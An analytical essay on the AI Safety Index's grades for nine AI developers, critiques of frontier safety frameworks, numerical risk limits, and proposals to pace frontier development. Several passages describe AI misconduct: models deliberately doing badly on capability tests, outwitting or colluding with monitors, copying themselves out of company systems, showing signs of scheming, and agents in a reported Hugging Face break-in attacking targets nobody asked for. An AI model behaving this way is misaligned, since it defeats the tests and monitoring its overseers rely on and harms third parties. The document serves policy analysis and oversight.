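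## Why the AI Safety Index grades frameworks higher than existential safety

Auditors under the White House Accord will check each company against controls it designs itself, but the AI Safety Index, the leading outside assessment of AI developers, grades them all on the same scales. In its Summer 2026 edition, published by the Future of Life Institute in July, Anthropic earned a B- for its safety frameworks and a D+ for existential safety. Every other company with a framework also got a lower grade for existential safety than for its framework. The main reason is that reviewers graded frameworks largely on what they contain, but graded existential safety on whether a company has a strategy that is likely to work.

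### How the institute produces a grade

The edition covers nine companies, which the institute chose mainly for the capability of their models. Until June 3, 2026, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public sources such as company policies, research papers, test results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

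Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

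| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

These grades come from the institute's tables, which its text contradicts in two places. The text lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The text also lists the highest grade for existential safety as a C-, but the tables show no grade above D+.

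Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall grade, so a company can do fairly well without a plan for existential risk. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9. A company with an F on existential safety could still earn a B- overall if it averaged a B+ in the other five domains.

### What a B means in each domain

The institute gives reviewers a short description of each grade. A framework earns a B if it covers the key risks, has defined thresholds and oversight, and leaves only minor gaps. A reviewer can check most of this by reading the document. For existential safety, a B requires clear alignment goals and technical methods "likely to prevent catastrophic risks". A reviewer cannot tell from a company's strategy whether its methods meet that standard, because nobody has shown how to keep control of systems much more capable than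 people.

A company could therefore improve its framework grade considerably by rewriting a document. The institute recommends that Anthropic restore its promise to pause, that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind establish who has the authority to make safety decisions. Companies might find these changes hard to live by, but making them doesn't require a scientific discovery, whereas earning a high grade for existential safety probably does.

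### Anthropic's two grades

The four framework indicators follow the usual steps of risk management: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Reviewers considered version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy together with its Frontier Compliance Framework. This helped Anthropic on risk identification, because the compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and manipulation. But neither document specifies how Anthropic would look for new kinds of danger before releasing a model.

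Anthropic also had material for the other three indicators, including its thresholds, its estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards, and the annual outside check of its procedures. Its policy protects employees who report violations. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

The reviewers also criticized the company's retreat from its promise to pause, which one said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The B- is still reasonable under the institute's scale, because a framework can lose its strictest promise and keep most of the features that count toward the grade.

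The indicators for existential safety are the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The institute found several partial strategies from Anthropic, but no explicit one explaining how the company would ensure that AGI was aligned or under control. In 2023 Anthropic described six areas of research and three possible futures, which differed in how hard alignment turned out to be. In 2025 Amodei set the goal of having interpretability tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, proposed continuous testing with overlapping safety mechanisms. These documents give directions for research, but no argument that it will succeed in time.

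Anthropic's evidence on internal control was mixed. Its policy includes a plan to log and analyze all critical AI development, but it lists stricter controls, such as dividing up access within the company, only as recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also expects AI to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that capable systems could deceive people or obscure the evidence. In its survey response on safeguards for broad internal use, the company described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied with the product, the type of harm and the use.

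Anthropic did much better on research. The institute counted 46 Anthropic publications since 2023 that could help prevent extreme harm, compared with 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and 9 from Meta. Anthropic also funds and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time and gives others free credits to use its models, although it gives only a few testing partners deeper access.

According to the institute, the top three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and support for outsiders. Anthropic's D+ is therefore mostly credit for working on the problem. Counting publications rewards volume, and a company could publish a lot without getting much closer to a solution. A reviewer who considered only whether Anthropic had a plan could have justified a lower grade.

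### Strategies at the other companies

OpenAI had fewer publications than Anthropic but more concrete monitoring, and got the same grade. One of its most capable reasoning models reviews the work of its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Meta had added loss of control to its framework, but the institute found that the company had no existential safety strategy and gave it an F.

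The finding of "no explicit strategy" is hardest to accept for Google DeepMind, whose researchers published a long plan for AGI in 2025. The institute lists that plan under the company's research agenda, and it distinguishes strategies declared by leaders from proposals by safety researchers. The distinction matters because Google DeepMind has not committed to following the plan. But a detailed strategy that a company has not adopted is still more useful than no strategy. The published evidence does not clearly explain why the institute gave Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI, which has no equally detailed plan, a D+.

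### "Detection is not prevention"

Reviewers also doubted that the leading companies' technical methods would be enough. One argued that interpretability cannot be the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention": developers might discover that a model has dangerous goals without knowing how to remove them. The reviewer also said that solving most problems would leave some unsolved, and that studying a model's internals ignores the context in which people use it.

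Detection can lead to prevention if a developer has already decided to stop when it finds a serious problem. The objection is therefore stronger against Anthropic now that the company has dropped its general promise to pause. Researchers at the companies have also lowered their hopes for interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks to more practical uses of partial understanding.

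A reviewer also objected to alignment itself, arguing that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, happened because models were too eager to please their users or too willing to obey malicious ones. This is a good argument against training models simply to do what users want. But most developers mean more than obedience by alignment, and would call a model that helps a criminal misaligned. The incidents show that current alignment methods are unreliable, but they don't show that alignment is the wrong goal.

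None of the nine companies has a public plan that puts numerical limits on the risk of failure. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) quotes Russell asking for proof that the annual risk of losing control is no more than one in a hundred million, a standard he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors.

No company could prove this with present methods, so the low grades partly measure how immature the science is. Companies could still do more than they have. They do not need to have solved alignment to publish a rough estimate, explain its assumptions and name a level of risk at which they would stop.

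### Changes since earlier editions

The first edition of the AI Safety Index, in November 2024, covered six companies. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight, and the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic had the best score in every domain. No company scored above a D on existential safety, and The Independent reported that Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all got an F. All five got an F again in Summer 2026, as did Mistral, which the institute had added.

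Anthropic and OpenAI rose to a D+, which is surprising because the reviewers also concluded that both companies, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. The indicators do not explain the rise, since the only two new ones concern current harms. New research or better monitoring might explain it, but so might a small change in how the panel graded. Trager was new to the panel, and if three people graded the domain, one of them giving a C instead of a D would raise the average by a full step. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

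xAI fell from a D overall to an F, and for the first time since the first edition it did not return the survey. Meta had been the only American company not to answer the Winter 2025 survey, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). By Summer 2026 Meta had answered the survey and published a fuller framework, and its overall grade rose from a D to a D+, even though it had dropped its instruction to stop development at the highest level of risk.

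### Stricter ways to grade a framework

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, developed the institute's four framework indicators and supplied evidence, but the institute's reviewers did the grading. SaferAI's own scores look much harsher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent.

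SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so these scores are better evidence of how strict its standard is than of where companies stand today. By the standards of other dangerous industries, even the best framework was missing most of what it needed. The index's B- means that Anthropic's framework has the main parts, with some gaps, not that Anthropic manages risk nearly as well as a nuclear operator.

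Stelling and colleagues also found that frameworks were weakest on some of the subjects that matter most for existential risk. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. If the index graded frameworks this strictly, those grades would probably be much closer to its grades for existential safety.

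The same study found that a company matching the best score any company earned on each governance criterion would have reached 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. For risk analysis and evaluation, matching the best scores would have yielded only 28 percent. Companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit, but none has worked out how to define and measure an acceptable risk from advanced AI.

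SaferAI scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A rubric from 2024 asks for more. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. The criteria fall into three groups:

- effectiveness, or whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it
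- adherence, or whether the company will follow it
- assurance, or whether outsiders can see enough to judge

To assess effectiveness, graders look for a clear causal path from the company's measures to lower risk, evidence that each step works, and agreement among experts. They also consider whether the framework would still work despite mistakes, for example because it has safety margins or several independent protections.

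Anthropic's policy would probably get very different marks for different threats. Its classifiers could plausibly lower the risk from known biological weapons, and tests provide some evidence that they work. For automated research, the case that the policy would lower the risk is incomplete, because Anthropic does not promise that its own measures will meet the standard it recommends for the industry. A grader could therefore rate the policy highly for openness and poorly for its likely effect on existential risk.

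| Assessment | Contents of the framework | Likely effect | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Main focus | Not directly | No |
| Index, safety frameworks | Main focus | Partly, through reviewers' judgment | No |
| Index, existential safety | Minor part | Main focus | Partly, through evidence of research and monitoring |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | Used as evidence | Yes | Yes |

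Alaga and colleagues did not apply their rubric to any company. They suggested grading through surveys, expert workshops or audits, and only an audit would give graders access to confidential information and key staff. Without that access, graders would find it very hard to judge whether a company adheres to its framework.

The index's risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out. Anthropic got a C+ in this domain, lower than its grade for frameworks. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people cause harm, and almost none had independent experts review its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which left the risks of that period largely unassessed.

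### How far to trust the grades

The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. Z.ai, for example, said in the survey that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not published one, and it got an F. The public cannot rely on an unpublished plan, even a good one, or notice if the company abandons it. A low grade for secrecy is therefore fair, as long as readers don't mistake it for proof that no plan exists.

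The institute also cannot verify most of what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. A company with poor monitoring could therefore improve its grade by exaggerating how well that monitoring works.

Some of the evidence was also out of date. Reviewers received xAI's August 2025 framework, although xAI had issued a new one at the end of December. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, which should mean an F under the grading scale, but reviewers credited both companies for having safety teams and gave them a D-. The difference between a D- and an F is therefore weak evidence about frameworks. The gap between Anthropic's two grades is much larger, and the evidence the institute published supports it.

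The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and it organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The index's indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. Both indicators are in the information sharing category, so they affect the overall grade but not the grades for frameworks or existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers also have serious concerns about advanced AI.

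Such concerns do not disqualify the panel, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also warned of extinction. But readers should separate what reviewers documented from what they inferred. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies do not go that far. Anthropic's allows the company to continue despite a high risk, which is not the same as planning to do so.

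The grades also predate the second half of 2026. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior, and Anthropic reached its automated research threshold and delayed its next model. Both decisions are evidence of restraint that the reviewers did not have. However, the break-in and the faster pace of research make the lack of a strategy more worrying.

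Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models. Its customers can inspect its models and add the safety controls they need, and the company thinks it is risky for a few firms to decide in private what is safe. Openness does help outside researchers, and the institute noted this in Mistral's favor under support for external research. But customers' controls cannot protect against someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

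## The argument that frameworks cannot limit the risk of extinction

The AI Safety Index criticizes companies for lacking a strategy on existential risk, but it still grades frameworks as useful documents that companies could improve. Other critics doubt that frameworks of the current kind can limit the risk of extinction at all, because a developer that follows one guards only against the dangers it has thought of and can test for, and never estimates how much risk is left.

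Collman, Rogero and Brewer made this argument in April 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as their view rather than that of the whole institute. They argue that developers have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, that developers' tests and safeguards leave dangerous gaps, and that developers' writing hides the hard problems. They add that an AI system, unlike a bridge or a reactor, can subvert attempts to assess it.

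The review covered the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies have since replaced those versions, so some of the criticism no longer applies.

### No strategy for unknown dangers

Most projects have a limit to how badly they can fail. A bridge collapse can't kill a billion people, but AI developers say their own work could lead to human extinction. Collman and colleagues conclude that a developer should estimate the total risk it imposes on society and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. To do this, it would need to ask how likely it is to overlook a dangerous ability, miss the ability in tests, or have no adequate safeguard, and how much risk would remain after it had done what it could. The researchers found no framework with a process for answering these questions.

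They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting mines, and takes precautions against those they can't yet detect. Companies did best at avoiding the dangers they could detect, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also published research that helps with detection. Companies largely lacked precautions against undetected dangers.

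Persuasion is their clearest example. Anthropic's 2025 policy made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand the ability well enough. The same policy required a compelling case that none of the threats the company had left unexamined posed a substantial risk. Anthropic could have met this requirement by arguing that the risk from persuasion was small, but its lack of understanding was not evidence that the risk was small.

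Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, offers a partial answer. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he argues that developers do not need perfect foresight, because many threats call for the same safeguards. Strong security around model weights, for example, might also protect against a danger that nobody has yet described. This argument is strong for dangers that begin with theft but weak for a danger that comes from the model's own goals, because the developer will be running that model itself.

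The original design of safety frameworks addressed this argument better. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) acknowledged that if AI could cause human extinction, adequate safeguards might require major advances in basic science, which could take long and unpredictable amounts of time. A developer might therefore commit to an indefinite pause. A company with such a rule doesn't need a complete strategy in advance, because the rule requires it to stop if it doesn't have one.

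That answer has weakened since 2023. Anthropic first dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, then dropped its promise to pause. Google DeepMind no longer mentions pausing, and of the three companies only OpenAI still makes a general promise to halt. On this point, the criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic and Google DeepMind than it did in April 2025.

### Gaps in the tests

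Collman and colleagues argue that companies treated test results as the most a model could do, even though a poor result doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to investigate and overrule a worrying result, but had no equivalent way to discover that a reassuring result was wrong.

They also dispute the idea behind Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, that a developer can identify the minimum abilities a model needs to cause a given harm. A model might help engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, because it is very good at learning new skills, or because it can plan a project and delegate the work. A test of biological knowledge would miss the last two routes. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses one threshold on a developer's list may have crossed others that the developer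 did not think to include.

One reply is that developers can leave a margin. Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment paper that a developer can require safeguards when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests a more systematic version, in which standards bodies would define "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that make up a more dangerous one. Every company would test for the same list and use the results in its safety cases. This would make frameworks easier to compare and could give earlier warnings, but a model could still develop a dangerous ability through component abilities that the list omits.

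Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered this objection by applying biological safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. This reduces the risk of missing an ability that a company is already testing for, but not one that it isn't. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which showed signs of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, when the company's framework at the time did not cover scheming.

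Collman and colleagues also noticed that Anthropic had standards for releasing a model and for securing its weights, but none for training it. Training can itself be dangerous if a model becomes able to act against its developer before anyone has assessed it. This objection seems well founded, since OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face before release. OpenAI's newer safeguards and the White House Accord both cover training, but Google DeepMind's framework still requires no safeguards against misalignment at that stage.

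### A system that can subvert its own assessment

The comparison with other dangerous industries fails when a model can recognize that it is being tested. A capable model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas a reactor doesn't change its behavior when an inspector is watching. Collman and colleagues warn that testers may have only a short time, or perhaps none, to detect a particular ability before models learn to hide it. Tests would then be least reliable after a large jump in ability, when developers would need them most.

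Monitoring has a similar problem. If Google DeepMind uses a weaker model to monitor its best one, the stronger model may outwit it. If it uses another copy of the same model, the two may collude. Researchers can make either failure less likely, but Collman and colleagues know of no robust solution.

A threshold can also come too late for any safeguard to work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* points to the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, under which a model could be rated Critical for autonomy if it was able to copy itself out of the company's systems despite the security then in place. By that point, the model could also escape OpenAI's other protections. The paper concludes that a developer should not train or keep a model that comes close to this threshold.

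Some tests can still be useful, but safety cases that rely on tests and monitoring become weaker as models improve, and GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic has conceded this problem in its recommendations for the industry, which account for the possibility that AI systems manipulate the evidence about their own safety, but it has not promised to meet that standard itself.

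### What the wording leaves out

Collman and colleagues inserted words they thought the companies had omitted from their frameworks. They added "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its current safeguards were appropriate for all its models. In Google DeepMind's description of safeguards for models that pose severe risks, they added that these were only the models the company had assessed as posing them. Without these words, the frameworks leave out the possibility that the assessment is wrong, which is the possibility a framework for extreme risks most needs to address.

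xAI's draft contained a similar gap. The company wrote that its safeguards were adequate only if its model's benchmark scores stayed within stated limits. A reader could easily take this to mean that good scores made the safeguards adequate, which does not follow.

The authors suspect that competition explains much of this. An honest estimate of total risk might frighten investors and persuade politicians to intervene, so a company has a strong incentive not to make one. In 2025 they could only infer this pressure from the outside, but Karnofsky has since described it from within Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defense of the 2026 rewrite, he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked certain dangerous abilities, because its policy would otherwise have required it to pause or slow down. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable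 judgments as a result.

Karnofsky and the critics draw opposite conclusions from this pressure. He thinks a company will assess risk more honestly if an alarming result doesn't automatically force it to stop, which was one reason Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with Risk Reports. But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by having someone outside the company assess the risk, while keeping the promise to pause. GovAI accepts that the old policy created a bad incentive, but expects that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

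Risk Reports have improved Anthropic's communication, but the August 2026 report was still more reassuring in public than in private about the speed of AI research, so the incentive has not disappeared.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Soon after Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, critics familiar with other dangerous industries objected that it set no maximum acceptable probability of disaster. A capability threshold identifies a possible source of harm, but risk managers normally start with the harm itself and decide how likely an accident of a given size can be before they must change or stop the project. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, expects reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

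Without a numerical limit on risk, nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous once it enables most people with a biology degree to make a weapon. Whether a model that enables only a tenth of them to do so is acceptable depends on how many attacks would follow and how much risk society will accept. Words such as "unlikely" don't help much, because they may mean one chance in ten to one reader and one in a thousand to another.

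The Federation of American Scientists made the same complaint about the first frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. It recommended that each company state the likelihood and severity of the harm it was prepared to risk, in numbers where possible, so that others could judge whether its thresholds were strict enough.

Small risks add up over many releases. Suppose, only as an illustration, that every release of an advanced model carries an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance that 100 releases all go safely is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Most people would accept a risk of one in a thousand for many purposes, but few would accept a risk of almost one in ten to the survival of humanity.

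The total depends heavily on how the risks are related and whether developers learn from experience. These figures are also hypothetical:

| Assumption about the 100 releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each carries an independent 0.1 percent risk | 9.5 percent |
| They share one possible flaw, so either all would fail or none would | 0.1 percent |
| There is a one-in-ten chance that the developer is wrong and the risk is really 1 percent each time | About 15 percent |
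| Lessons from each release cut the risk of the next by a twentieth | About 2 percent |
| More capable models make each release 2 percent riskier than the one before | About 27 percent |

Correlation between releases lowers the total risk if the risk of each release stays the same, because the dangerous cases overlap. If every model depends on the same alignment method and that method works, all of them may be safe. But a developer that relies on one method can also be wrong about every model at once, which is why the third case is worse than the first.

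Learning from failures lowers the total risk only if the early failures are small and visible, as the Hugging Face break-in was. Each new generation of AI may also bring dangers that people could not have discovered from the last one.

A developer that approves each release separately can easily overlook the total risk. To keep the risk from 100 independent releases to about 1 percent, it would have to limit each one to about 0.01 percent, and if several companies were making releases, they would have to share the 1 percent. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover many models together, but nobody can add up judgments expressed in words across reports or companies.

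### Would a number be false precision?

Defenders of frameworks can reply that nobody knows enough to supply these probabilities. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) contrasts AI with nuclear power. A nuclear risk assessment concentrates on a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. AI could cause harm in many more ways, and the most worrying systems don't exist yet. AI also has no past disasters from which to calculate a frequency and no proven safety programs to copy, so good estimates may not be available until after dangerous systems exist.

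Karnofsky therefore recommends that companies develop risk management the way they develop products, by adopting an imperfect version early and revising it often. In his view, a company that can't yet make a rigorous commitment is more likely to make none than to wait and make a better one. By this reasoning, critics should focus less on missing rigor and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. He disclosed in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His argument doesn't depend on that interest, but it supports giving those companies time.

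The statistics support him on one point, that a developer could not establish a very low risk from its safety record alone. If the true risk were 0.1 percent per release, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in 3,000 releases. No company will release that many advanced models before it has to make its most important decisions. A precise figure would have to come from a chain of arguments about how models behave, and an error in any of them could throw the figure off by more than its decimal places suggest.

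Collman and colleagues reply that a company should publish an estimate of the risk even if it is a guess, and revise it as evidence arrives. They would accept a company's statement that it sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from causes it has not anticipated. This would inform readers, because a risk of 20 percent calls for a different decision from one of 0.2 percent. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

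A rough numerical estimate of the risk is better than none, provided the company gives a range and explains its assumptions. But the Federation of American Scientists rightly warns that developers might meet a numerical target mechanically and stop using their judgment. A company under commercial pressure could also choose assumptions that produce a comforting result, though outsiders could at least see those assumptions and challenge them.

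The charge of false precision applies much less to a limit on risk than to an estimate of it, because a company can choose a limit now, without the evidence an estimate needs. For example, it could promise to stop if it could not persuade independent reviewers that the annual chance of an irreversible catastrophe from its systems was below a stated figure. It would not need to know the true chance, and it would stop if the reviewers remained too uncertain.

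This objection still holds in 2026. None of the companies in the AI Safety Index had published a numerical limit, and Anthropic has not said how unlikely a catastrophe must be before it will continue.

### Harm that no single model causes

Even a company with a risk limit would need a way to measure its risk, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, questions whether the frameworks provide one. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so developers infer it from test scores and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A social scientist might similarly infer someone's risk of reoffending from their criminal record. Such a measure should capture what it is meant to measure, and different assessors should reach similar results.

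Kasirzadeh mainly examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Many plausible disasters don't fit that definition. Competition over advanced AI might start an arms race that ends in war, or AI propaganda might gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. In both cases AI would be one important cause among several, and testing one more model before release would reveal little about the danger.

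Models that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. An attacker might give the harmless parts of a task to a powerful model that refuses dangerous requests, and the rest to a weaker model that doesn't. Widespread automation could likewise increase risk across an economy without any one system crossing a threshold. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and tracing long chains of causes, but warns that the results might not hold in the real world.

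Red-teaming has limits even for a single model. Its results depend on the testers' skill and imagination, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Customers may also use the model in ways the testers did not expect. Kasirzadeh therefore favors a precautionary approach at higher levels of danger, with larger safety margins and a gradual release in which the developer has to show that each stage is safe before starting the next. Kasirzadeh also favors financial consequences for developers that wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe.

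Karnofsky had already accepted part of this criticism. He wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that if-then commitments suit a small number of sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. For gradual harm, he thought it might be better to watch for dangerous trends and react to them. That could work if the harm remains reversible, but if people gradually hand control to AI, they may be unable to react by the time the trend is obvious.

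Anthropic has partly met the objection about indirect causes, because its sabotage threshold covers actions that only raise the odds of a later catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still start from routes to harm they can foresee. All three frameworks still largely omit slow and structural risks.

### Reducing risk and limiting it

The people who proposed if-then commitments never expected them to be enough. METR argued in 2023 that good frameworks would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but that voluntary promises would not contain that risk. METR saw frameworks as a first step that cautious companies could take while governments prepared rules. After readers objected that its article seemed to offer frameworks as a substitute for regulation, METR revised it to make clear that they were not.

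METR's main argument was that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a condition for stopping. Someone who expects catastrophic abilities soon can support a promise to stop when they appear, and so can someone who thinks they will never appear, because that person doesn't expect to have to stop. A company that makes the promise also has to work out which safeguards it will need and by when. METR noted that all of this relies on tests accurate enough to detect the condition, and was not sure anyone could build them.

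Frameworks do seem to change what companies do. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks, though he is unsure whether the protections were worth all the effort and does not place this kind of misuse among the most extreme risks. This success is therefore also consistent with the critics' argument, because they expect frameworks to work best against threats that developers already understand.

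The deepest disagreement is about what counts as success. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky rejects the idea that humanity faces near-certain disaster unless safety measures improve dramatically, and wants frameworks to reduce risk as much as they can for a given cost to the business. Collman and colleagues think that with superintelligence, dealing with almost every catastrophic threat would still be a failure, because a single mistake could be final. If the remaining risk is moderate, partial improvements could together save a great many lives. If it is very high, they may make little difference. A company can't tell which situation it is in without an estimate of total risk.

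Frameworks may also fail because people become used to warning signs. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since shown such behavior, and companies have not paused. The essay recommends that they now act as if they had committed to those conditions. A defender could answer that the conditions would have stopped models that turned out not to be catastrophic, so companies were right to revise their expectations. But if developers can always redefine the danger when they reach it, no condition they set will make them stop.

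Commenters on Karnofsky's defense, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, made a similar complaint in 2026. One argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Another thought the main safety reason for having such policies was that they tied a pause to dangerous abilities. A defender replied that the approach had always depended on governments turning company policies into law. Since that now seemed extremely unlikely, the defender thought it made sense for Anthropic to rely on transparency instead.

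Both sides agree that companies can't limit the risk of extinction alone. Karnofsky wrote that frameworks could not by themselves make the risk from AI very low, and that "we can't leave this up to the companies". The Federation of American Scientists reached the same conclusion by comparing AI with climate change. It argued that no single company's emissions cause the sea to rise, and that a promise by one company does little about a danger that comes from all of them together. It supported frameworks as better than none, but warned that they might make companies look so responsible that governments would feel less need to act.

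Events since then partly support both sides. The laws in California, New York and the European Union support METR's hope that voluntary practice would make regulation easier. In 2024 Karnofsky thought governments might be able to turn proven if-then commitments into regulation in about two years. By February 2026 he saw nothing close to a law that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. The European code comes closest, but it lets each company propose its own definition of acceptable risk.

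## Proposals to slow frontier development across companies

A safety framework applies only to the company that wrote it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some of their protections depend on what other developers do. Between July and November 2026, employees and leaders of these companies proposed ways for AI companies to slow frontier development together.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. A promise to slow down then means little without penalties for breaking it. But a company whose leaders fear extinction might prefer to slow down if it knew that its rivals were doing the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable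 verification could then be enough without penalties.

The companies' own statements fit an assurance game better. OpenAI complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If this uncertainty is the main obstacle, outside inspectors could remove much of it. A slowdown would need a law with penalties if commercial pressure matters more than the companies admit.

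### From the employee letter to OpenAI's limits

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed by the following day (Nolan, 2026), and the count was 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

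Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign the same text. The request was also practical, since governments can't enforce a limit on training they can't detect. But the signers did not say when governments should use this ability or who should decide.

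In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should already be slowing down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

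He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now considers current models a "gold mine" for such research, and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

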